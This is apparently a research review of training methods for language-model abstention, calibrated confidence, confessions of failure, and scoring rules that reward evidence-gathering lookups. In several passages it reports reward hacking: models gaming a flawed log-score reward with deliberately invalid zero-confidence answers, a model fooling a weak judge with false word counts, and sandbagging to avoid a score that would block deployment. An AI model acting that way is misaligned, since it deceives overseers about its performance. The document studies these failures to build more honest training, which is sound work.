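Zhang and colleagues found a small gain that holds however heavily errors are penalized. They set the credit for abstaining on each question according to how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly, with less credit for easier questions. One agent trained this way got 50.9% right and 26.6% wrong. An agent with a fixed credit of 0.2 abstained about as often but got 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong. Both agents had learned from examples how to search before they were rewarded for abstaining. Without those examples, an agent with the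 same question-by-question credit didn't collapse completely, but it got only 44.1% right.

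## Training models to state honest confidence

When a model is trained to abstain below 50% confidence, the user learns only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. That is little help to someone who needs 90% confidence before acting on an answer. If the model states a probability with every answer, each user can apply their own threshold.

Damani and colleagues train models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

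y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the agent in the running example can't make the lookup and answers A. If it states its true confidence of 60%, it earns 0.84 when A is right and −0.36 when A is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 when A is right and −1 when A is wrong, for an average of 0.2.

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

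p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

If the agent reports its confidence honestly, the last term is zero and it earns p². Since p² rises with p, the agent also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Answering B with an honest confidence of 40% would earn only 0.16, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier score alone, an honest A would earn −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

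### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. Subtracting it from correctness gives a reward of 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At 60%, the honest agent expects

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07.

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores ln 1 = 0. The agent therefore scores higher by writing nonsense than by giving its best answer, though 60% is still the best confidence to state if it answers A.

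Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest agent whose answer has probability p of being right states q = p and earns an expected reward of V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Under a proper rule, a small change in q has no first-order effect on the expected reward at q = p, so V changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). A better answer therefore earns more only if, at the same stated confidence, the reward is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. With the Brier score that difference is 2p, which is never negative. With the logarithmic score it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below about 27%. As p rises from zero, the honest agent's expected reward under the logarithmic score falls from zero until that point and does not return to zero until p reaches about 65%.

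Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five possible outcomes of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Training with the Brier version produced 34% accuracy, while the logarithmic version led the model to give the invalid answer almost every time. But training doesn't always lead a model to exploit an incentive to answer wrongly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the Brier version, with no sign of deliberate errors.

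### Accuracy and calibration with the combined reward

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions lacked both passages needed for the answer, and another third lacked one. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

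| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| 0-or-1 reward, second model rates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Training on mathematics with RLCR gave a calibration error of 10 points on maths tests, compared with 26 for the 0-or-1 reward, and accuracy was nearly equal. On other subjects, the error was 25 points with RLCR and 49 with the 0-or-1 reward, and RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

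Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained on 0-or-1 rewards to first analyse its doubts lowered its HotpotQA error only from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9, still far below the other model's 34.

However, a model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's score was only a little better, at 0.21. Its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in 69% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Its confidence was therefore accurate on average but only moderately good at identifying errors. The gain in calibration was also smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration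 error on HotpotQA fell from 36 points to 23.

A single confidence score also leaves out other plausible answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one medical case, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On this diagnosis test, its three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a single-answer model. However, its first choice was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

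### Which combined rewards keep both properties

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which pairs f and g reward both honesty and best effort. They prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every q. This makes the honest report a turning point of the expected reward.
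- That shared value is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- As q approaches zero, f is at least as large as g.

For RLCR, the shared value is −2 throughout, and f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. The third condition therefore only just holds, and giving the Brier penalty any more weight breaks it. With double weight, an honest answer earns 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%.

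Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from a fixed bonus, every reward meeting the conditions is a weighted combination of the error penalties used for abstention thresholds. For example, suppose the same answer is scored at every threshold t, and the model answers when its stated confidence is above t and abstains otherwise. The average of these scores, weighted by 2(1 − t), equals the RLCR reward.

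They trained three small models with these and other rewards. The table shows what an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn, followed by the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on medium-difficulty questions from HotpotQA with some passages removed and from a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Honest 60% earns | HotpotQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
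| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 42.5% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.36 | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| RLCR, double Brier weight | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 0.12 | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.07 | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Same, log weight 0.19 | 1 + 0.19 ln q | 0.19 ln(1 − q) | 0.47 | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0.23 | 40.0% | 22.6% |

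The double-weight and full logarithmic rewards fail the third condition, and the model exploited both by sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy on HotpotQA from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. The same reward did almost no harm on an easier mathematics set, presumably because most honest answers there were likely enough to be right that giving them earned more than "Unknown". A developer who tested a reward only on easy problems could therefore miss the flaw.

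The logarithmic score works for any confidence above about 0.5% if its weight is reduced to 0.19. The hybrid meets all three conditions everywhere, but it lost 17 points of accuracy on the hard mathematics set. The proof describes only the best policy, which training may not reach.

Two rewards can both be highest on average when a model reports its true chance of being correct, yet penalize inaccurate reports differently. If the true chance is 60%, RLCR deducts an average of 0.04 for reporting either 80% or 40%, compared with reporting 60%. The hybrid deducts 0.08 for 80% and 0.04 for 40%, so it penalizes overconfidence more. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with rewards that were harsher on overconfidence tended to be less overconfident, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers.

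### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Damani and colleagues reported hardly any loss of accuracy, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss on harder problems. Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with RLCR and 40.0% when trained with ordinary GRPO, a gap of about two of the competition's 30 problems. On one set of programming problems, the scores were 26.7% and 32.0%. RLCR scored slightly higher on the easier MATH-500 set. Across five maths tests, it averaged 56.5%, against 57.4% for GRPO, when both models stated their confidence.

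Their explanation is that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that lowers its confidence also tends to lower its accuracy. This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best policy, not how training reaches it.

DCPO rewards the two parts of a reply separately. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward affects only the stated confidence. Accuracy averaged 60.8%, about the same as ordinary GRPO without a stated confidence. Calibration error was 13 points, compared with 14 for RLCR.

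Their confidence reward isn't proper. It penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the answer's correctness with the success rate of the group of attempts. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its attempts right, can't tell which, and the two parts count equally. The target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one, so the average gap is smallest if the agent always reports 80% rather than 60%. The good results suggest that separating the two rewards mattered more in this experiment than using a proper confidence reward. Damani and colleagues also tried training the confidence separately, starting from a model already trained on 0-or-1 rewards, and got a calibration error of 8 points, compared with RLCR's 3.

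A developer can also avoid reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then look at the probability it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100%. The training loss is

Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where πᵢ is the probability of stating i%. The loss is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right. Training needs to know only whether each answer was correct.

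Training Llama-3.1-8B with ConfTuner on HotpotQA cut its calibration error on that dataset from 48 points to 4. Its average error on four unseen datasets fell from 23 points to 13. Results depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's error on HotpotQA fell only from 63 points to 42.

### What the trained confidence tracks

All of these methods do worse on unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated why by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models predicted before answering, and training reduced the squared gap between the prediction and the probability the model gave the correct option. On topics kept out of training, the trained models' confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence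 that untrained models stated in words.

The researchers then compared confidence with the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it always picks the same one. With two options, a model that picks the same one 95% of the time has a consistency of 0.71, whether that option is right or wrong.

On medical topics outside the training set, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a blind guess among four options, although its actual accuracy was often lower because it repeatedly chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84).

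Models trained on arithmetic stated confidence that tracked their accuracy on arithmetic, apparently because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When the models were tested on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency instead. The less a question resembled those in training, the more confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Confidence also began to track consistency earlier in training than it began to track accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate consistency from its own state for any question, whereas it has to learn from its results how accurate it is on a particular subject.

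Consistency is still a useful guide, because a competent model usually repeats right answers. Checking it can expose errors that vary between attempts, but a mistaken belief that the model holds firmly can look the same as knowledge. In a small test reported in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), one model got nine of 100 trivia questions wrong and another got eight wrong. Three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer for four of the first model's errors and two of the second's, so asking again would have made those answers look more reliable.

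On an unfamiliar subject, an agent trained to state honest confidence may still assign A a probability of 95% when the correct probability is 60%. It would then assign no value to the lookup that could correct it. Outside evidence or a record of the agent's results on similar questions can expose the error.

Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without written reasoning, so their findings may not apply to RLCR, which trains models to reason about their doubts. But RLCR's calibration error also rose from 3 points to 21 outside its training domain.

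### Rewarding admissions of failure

A confidence score is a single number for how likely an answer is to be right, but an agent may also need to report that it skipped a check, guessed what an instruction meant or broke a rule. OpenAI's *confessions* method asks the model to follow its answer with a separate report on what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and what remained uncertain. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a judge rewards this report only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

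They expect the model to be honest because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time, so the trick earns more. Denying the trick afterwards might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but pointing to the line of code that contains it should convince the judge more often.

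An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge counted words badly. The model learned to print "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge rewarded them.

In a later training run, the model became more likely to report bad behaviour as a failure in its confessions when it had occurred, and its confessions changed little when it hadn't. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Most of the apparent misses there were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

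Confessions, like trained confidence, can't flag a false answer that the model firmly believes. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's answers, so it could in principle affect those answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an add-on set of weights that is switched off while the model does its main task.

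### Whether honest reports survive further training

A developer may teach a model to admit failure and later train it on outcome rewards alone. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model that had learned from examples to report failure but had not been trained on confessions. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The researchers then trained it for 300 steps of GRPO, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle, and repeated the training 20 times.

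Further training made the model's honesty unpredictable but did not reliably remove it. Across runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate changed little, from 68% before the training to 63% after, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. Even changing only how the computer grouped and rounded its calculations produced admission rates from 19% to 85%.

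The same instability appeared with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should write it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt did determine it, the model followed the rule almost perfectly in nearly every run. The instability therefore seems to affect any habit that the training leaves open. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread, so it isn't universal.

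Feng and colleagues reduced the spread in the admission rate by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation fell from 19 percentage points to 9, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. With a larger model, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and the solve rate rose by 7 points.

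Directly rewarding admissions can also restore them, unless exploration collapse has already removed them from the model's attempts, so keeping the honesty reward throughout training would be safer. Barak and colleagues say this is feasible for confessions because the judge that scores them needs no answer key and can be used alongside any task.

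## Which scoring rules pay most for gathering evidence

An agent that has learned to report its confidence honestly may still decline a lookup that would raise that confidence from 60% to 90%. Strictly proper scoring rules all reward honest reports, but they differ widely in how much more they reward a forecaster who gathers evidence first.

### The honest forecaster's expected score

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes that A has probability p and reports it honestly. Any given report scores a if A is right and b if B is right. A forecaster with belief p therefore expects a score of pa + (1 − p)b from that report, which is a straight line when plotted against p. Under a proper rule, the honest report gives the highest expected score, so G follows the upper edge of all these lines. G is therefore convex, meaning it can run straight or bend upwards but never bends downwards.

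A lookup replaces the current belief with one of several possible beliefs. Its value is the average of G after the lookup minus G before it. In the running example, this is

0.625 × G(0.9) + 0.375 × G(0.1) − G(0.6).

Because G is convex, the result is never negative. It is zero if G runs straight across all the beliefs the lookup could produce.

Doubling every payment doubles the value of a lookup, so the table puts all the rules on a common scale, with payments between 0 and 1. The Brier score becomes a reward of 1 − (q − y)². The spherical rule awards the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The table leaves out the logarithmic rule because its penalty can be infinite. The last column uses the weaker lookup from the start of the report, which moves the agent from 60% to either 65% or 55% with equal chances.

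| Rule | G(p) | Value of the usual lookup | Value of the weak lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marking | the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier | 1 − p(1 − p) | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.18 | 0.0033 |
| Two lines, bent at 60% | the larger of p and 1 − 2p/3 | 0.3125 | 0.042 |

Under the last rule, a report above 60% earns 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right, for an expected score of p. A report below 60% earns 1/3 if A is right and 1 if B is right, for an expected score of p/3 + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p/3. Both expected scores equal 0.6 when p = 0.6. After the lookup, the agent expects 0.9 if the evidence favours A and 0.933 if it favours B. The weighted average is 0.9125, so the lookup is worth 0.9125 − 0.6 = 0.3125.

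With a fee of 0.2, the agent would look under right-or-wrong marking and under the bent rule. Under the Brier rule, it would honestly report 60% without looking. The Brier rule gets the agent to report an exact probability but rewards looking half as much. The bent rule rewards looking the most but shows only which side of 60% the agent's belief is on, because reports of 61% and 99% get the same score.

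A score that weights the bent rule 90% and the Brier rule 10% again makes the exact belief the only best report, and the lookup is worth 0.296. But the incentive for precision is tiny, since an agent that reports 99% when it believes 90% loses less than 0.001 on average.

### Early work on paying forecasters to learn

Economists first studied this problem in the case of hired experts. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), a forecaster predicts the average value of an uncertain quantity and can buy precision (the inverse of the variance) at a constant price per unit. The planner who pays the forecaster can't verify the price or the precision, and wants to minimise the total of the payments and the losses from bad forecasts.

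Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, describes the best contract in this setting as a penalty on the squared error plus a term that depends on the error of the initial belief. The size of the squared penalty controls effort. A forecaster who loses b for each unit of squared error and pays c for each unit of precision λ minimises b/λ + cλ by choosing λ = √(b/c), so the planner must quadruple the penalty to double the precision. A planner who doesn't know c can't tell what penalty a forecaster needs, so Osband also considered letting forecasters choose among contracts and making them compete. Of the two, competition tended to be much more valuable.

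Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, gave conditions under which a decision maker can use a strictly proper rule to get an expert to gather the amount of information the decision maker wants. The amount matters because a rule can also reward too much research.

### The best rule when the prior is known

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that 0.3125 is the most that any proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 can offer for gathering evidence in the running example. In their model, the forecaster chooses only whether to put in effort. The designer knows the forecaster's prior belief but doesn't need to know the cost of the effort or how reliable the resulting evidence is.

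The best curve has one bend, at the prior of 0.6. For any convex G, the straight lines from its value at 0.6 to its values at 0 and 1 lie on or above the curve. Replacing the curve with these lines therefore keeps G(0.6) the same and can raise but never lower the expected score after a lookup.

The limits on payment determine how sharp the bend can be. An agent who moves from a low report to a high one gains if A is right and loses if B is right. At 60% the two must balance on average, so the gain must be two-thirds of the loss. The loss can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed 2/3. The payments in the table reach this limit. Another version also reaches it by paying high reports 2/3 if A is right and 0 if B is right, and low reports 0 if A is right and 1 if B is right. It gives the same incentive because it only subtracts 1/3 from every report's payment when A is right, which lowers the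 average payment by 0.2 points.

The gap between the Brier rule and the best bounded rule depends on the lookup. Under the Brier rule, a lookup's value is the average squared change in belief it produces, so a lookup that changes beliefs only slightly is worth very little. Li and colleagues showed that if a lookup is worth c under the best bounded rule, it is worth at least c² under the Brier rule, and sometimes no more. A lookup worth 0.01 under the best rule could therefore be worth only 0.0001 under the Brier rule.

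The Brier rule looks better when the designer can't tell where to put the bend. The overconfident agent from earlier starts at 95% instead of 60%. It would estimate that the lookup is worth 0.003 under the rule bent at 60%, nothing under right-or-wrong marking, and 0.015 under Brier. Under a rule bent at 95%, the estimate would be 0.039. Li and colleagues proved that no single rule can guarantee more than 32 times as much as Brier across all priors.

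The problem arose in peer grading, where standard scoring rules had failed to make students review each other's work carefully. A review covers many points, and the obvious method is to score each point and take the average. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no points, each with a 50% chance of being yes, and a careful reading has a one-in-ten chance of settling each one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the careful reading raises the student's expected average by 0.05. If the student may instead choose one point to be marked on, the reading raises the expected score by 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it settles at least one point, but the teacher then learns little about the other nine.

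### When evidence comes in small pieces

A bend at the prior works for one lookup, but research often takes many small steps. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster can flip it any number of times, at a cost of c per flip, and must then state the probability that the next flip lands heads. After k heads in n flips, the right estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Ensemble weather forecasts work similarly, since each simulation run has the same cost and the forecast chance of rain is roughly the share of runs with rain.

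Under right-or-wrong marking, the first flip moves the estimated chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3 and raises the expected score by 1/6. If the first flip lands heads, a second moves the estimate to 3/4 or back to 1/2. Neither result gives the forecaster a reason to predict tails, so the second flip on its own adds nothing to the expected score. Under the Brier rule, the first flip adds 1/36 and the second adds 1/72.

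In general, after n flips the next one is worth about

p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2n²),

where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends at p. The forecaster stops when this falls below c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)) flips. Under the Brier rule, with a cost of 0.0001 per flip, that is about 50 flips for a fair coin and 30 for one that lands heads 90% of the time. The typical error shrinks with the fourth root of c, so a forecaster whose flips become 16 times cheaper will only halve the error.

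From this, Neyman and colleagues derive an "incentivization index",

∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4) dx.

When flips are cheap enough, the rule with the lower index leads to a smaller average error. For a fair comparison, every rule is scaled so that a forecaster who knows nothing has an expected score of 0 and one who knows every coin's true bias has an average score of 1. This scaling limits how much curvature a rule can have, and curvature near 50% uses up more of that limit than curvature near 0 or 100%.

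The best way to spend the budget depends on which errors matter. To reduce the average or squared error, the designer should put much of the curvature near 0% and 100%. The Brier payment hardly rises between 98% and 99%, while the best payment for squared error rises faster and faster. If only the very largest errors matter, the designer should put more of the curvature in the middle, where flips are noisiest. Neyman reports that the logarithmic score is close to the best rule for the fourth power of the error, and the Brier score for roughly the sixteenth. By this measure, the Brier score is popular more because it is simple than because it encourages effort.

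### When the designer doesn't know what the forecaster can learn

*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) assumes that the designer knows only which kinds of evidence the forecaster might have access to, and picks the rule that performs best in the worst case. The paper limits the honest forecaster's expected score to between 0 and 1 but doesn't limit individual payments, which can be negative. This brings the logarithmic rule back into the comparison.

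If the list has one entry, the best curve again has a single bend at the prior. In the running example, the lookup is then worth 0.78, compared with 0.60 under the Brier rule and 0.50 under the logarithmic rule, each scaled to this limit. But the forecaster must be able to cover a loss of 1.5 points if they report above 60% and B is right. If the list has several entries, the best curve can have several bends, and a computer can find them efficiently.

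Chen and Yu then consider evidence that accumulates indefinitely, so that each new piece changes the forecast less and less. In this setting, the Brier rule is the best smooth rule for evidence in general. Its curvature is the same at every belief, while any other smooth curve within the same limits must be flatter somewhere, and the worst case would fall there. For evidence like coin flips, the logarithmic rule is best. Its curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the p(1 − p) in the value of the next flip and makes that value the same whatever the current estimate.

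The same reasoning applies to a series of forecasters under Hanson's market scoring rule, where each starts from the previous person's forecast. Suppose someone inherits a forecast of 90% and could do research that would move it to 95% or 85%. On average, that research earns nothing with the curve bent at 60%, but it earns 0.0025 under the Brier rule, enough to justify research that takes very little effort.

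### Forecasters who dislike risk

All these results concern forecasters who care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona (2026) show in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that risk aversion can lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs under the Brier rule. Suppose an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success, and the Brier reward is out of 100. Reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while reporting 50% guarantees 75. The honest report has the higher average, 81.25, but a cautious enough analyst will prefer the guaranteed payment.

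Liu and Saona assume that the designer knows how much the forecaster dislikes risk, and that this doesn't change with wealth. With payments between 0 and 1, the best rule still has its bend at the prior. In the running example, the designer only has to replace the payment of 1/3 with the certain amount that the forecaster values as much as a one-in-three chance of a point. That amount is 0.26 for someone who values an even chance of a point at 0.42. The lookup is worth 0.36 to this forecaster, more than the 0.3125 it is worth to a risk-neutral one, because knowing more also reduces the risk. With extreme risk aversion, the lookup's value falls towards zero.

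Right-or-wrong marking has the advantage of staying proper at every level of risk aversion, because when only two payments are possible, everyone prefers a better chance of the higher one. Liu and Saona prove that it is essentially the only kind of rule with this property, apart from rules whose payments ignore the report. Wu reaches a similar rule for numerical forecasts when the designer has a fixed budget and wants as much precision as it can buy. For most common kinds of error, the best rule pays the whole budget if the forecast lands within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

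### Whether the results carry over to trained models

The forecasters in these models know their costs and what the evidence might show, and they choose the best course. A language model in training does none of this deliberately. Making a lookup more valuable affects training only by raising the average score of attempts that include one.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the one from reducing the Brier score directly, so the training still closely follows a scoring rule. If the developer knows the right answers, the direct method achieves the same result with less noise. But the direct method trains only the probabilities the model gives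 for the evidence it already has. Teaching the model to fetch more evidence still requires giving credit to the decision to look.

GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which may also make the common scale of 0 to 1 meaningless and can reverse the ranking of the rules. Suppose that half the attempts in a large group make the free lookup and the rest answer A at 60%. On questions where A is right, looking lowers the average right-or-wrong score by 0.06, because the evidence sometimes misleads, but raises the average Brier reward by 0.10, because the agent becomes more confident in a right answer. Across all questions, looking leads by the usual average of 0.30 under right-or-wrong marking and 0.15 under Brier before the division, and by 0.47 and 0.80 after it.

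A bent scoring rule would be harder to apply because, for every question, the trainer would need to know the model's belief before the lookup. The trainer could estimate that belief from attempts made without search. *SAAS* (2026), a method for reducing needless searches, already runs such attempts alongside ordinary ones, though it uses them to decide when to penalize searching.

Developers of search agents have mostly not changed the scoring rule. The rewards listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) include rewards for exact matches with the known answer, rewards for word overlap with it, and bonuses for searching again. *LexiHorizon* (2026) likewise adds a capped bonus for search calls, but only if the answer earns some credit.

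No published experiment appears to have trained language models under different proper scoring rules and compared how often they looked things up. Damani and colleagues come closest, but their models had nothing to look up. Their reward was correctness minus the Brier score, under which the lookup would be worth 0.225 on the common scale. Deducting 0.2 for each lookup would sharply test the theory. If the training doesn't divide rewards by their spread, the theory predicts that an agent in the running example will learn to look under right-or-wrong marking and under Damani's reward, but not under the Brier score for a forecast of A.

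## Paying agents for useful lookups and questions

A fixed bonus for every search would give an agent more reason to make the lookup in the running example, but a search that found nothing would earn the same bonus. An *information-gain reward* is instead larger the closer a search brings the agent to the correct answer.

### How the reward works

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, designed IGPO, on which several later methods build. The trainer knows the correct answer to every training question, so after each search it can check how likely the agent would be to give that answer. It takes the agent's work so far, adds a line saying that there is now enough information, adds the correct answer, and records the probability the model gives to those words. The reward for a search is

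ln P(correct answer after the search) − ln P(correct answer before it),

averaged over the answer's tokens. The final answer earns a separate reward for how closely its words match the correct ones. IGPO rescales the two kinds of reward separately within each group of attempts, then credits every search with its own gain plus a discounted sum of the rewards that followed it.

The running example is easier to follow if the reward is the change in the correct answer's probability, rather than in its logarithm. If A is correct, evidence for A raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and earns 0.3, while misleading evidence lowers it to 0.1 and loses 0.5. If B is correct, evidence for B earns 0.5 and evidence for A loses 0.3. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the lookup earns 0.3 on average.

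This equals the lookup's value under right-or-wrong marking, but the two measures can differ. For example, the weak lookup is worth nothing under that marking but still earns an average gain of 0.005.

The difference is larger and more useful for the overconfident agent that answers A whatever it finds. An outcome reward gives it nothing for looking, but an information-gain reward gives it 0.13 on average for the usual lookup, because the trainer measures the gain against the correct answer rather than the agent's opinion.

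*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that, on two sets of tasks where agents had to ask for information, the outcome reward rose during training while the quality of the questions stalled or fell. When hand-written rules or a stronger model interpreted the replies for the agents, good questions correlated much more strongly with success. The agents had been using the replies poorly, which obscured the value of good questions.

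Information gain can also guide training when every attempt at a question fails and so earns the same outcome reward. *IG-Search* (2026) gives an example in which two attempts ended in different wrong answers after searches of very different quality, and only the information gain reflected that difference. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) likewise rewards a good search even when a later reasoning error leads to a wrong answer. The same method gave a reward of −0.915 to a search for a magazine that returned a page about a song.

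### Does it beat an outcome reward?

In a small experiment, *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer HotpotQA questions by reading up to three documents. A frozen copy of the original model measured the gains, so the measure stayed the same throughout training. After 50 steps, CIGPO and ordinary GRPO both scored 0.43 for word overlap with the correct answer. By step 150, all of GRPO's answers were malformed. By step 200, CIGPO's overlap score had risen to 0.52, but its share of exactly correct answers had fallen to 15%, from 24% at step 100.

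Dou sampled only two attempts per question because of limited hardware. If both attempts broke the format, they received the same penalty, which gave GRPO no training signal. Larger groups, or any other reward that varied between attempts, might have prevented the collapse. The experiment is therefore better evidence for rewarding intermediate steps in general than for rewarding information in particular.

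Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, compared methods on three larger models and seven sets of questions. They argue that IGPO judges searches unfairly because an agent's first search, made with no evidence, usually brings the largest gain, so a good third search can look worse than a mediocre first one. Their method, A²TGPO, compares each search only with searches at the same point in other attempts. It also keeps long attempts from accumulating larger credits and allows bigger updates after more informative searches. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, first on questions that need several facts and then on questions that need one.

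| Model | GRPO | IGPO | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 / 55.0 | 44.9 / 55.1 | 48.1 / 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8 / 55.0 | 47.1 / 55.3 | 48.9 / 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 / 54.0 | 43.4 / 54.2 | 45.8 / 56.3 |

IGPO hardly improved on GRPO and did worse in one case. A²TGPO beat both in every case, by one to three points. With Qwen3-4B, on questions that required several facts, about two-fifths of A²TGPO's lead over IGPO came from changing the size of training updates, which doesn't affect what is rewarded.

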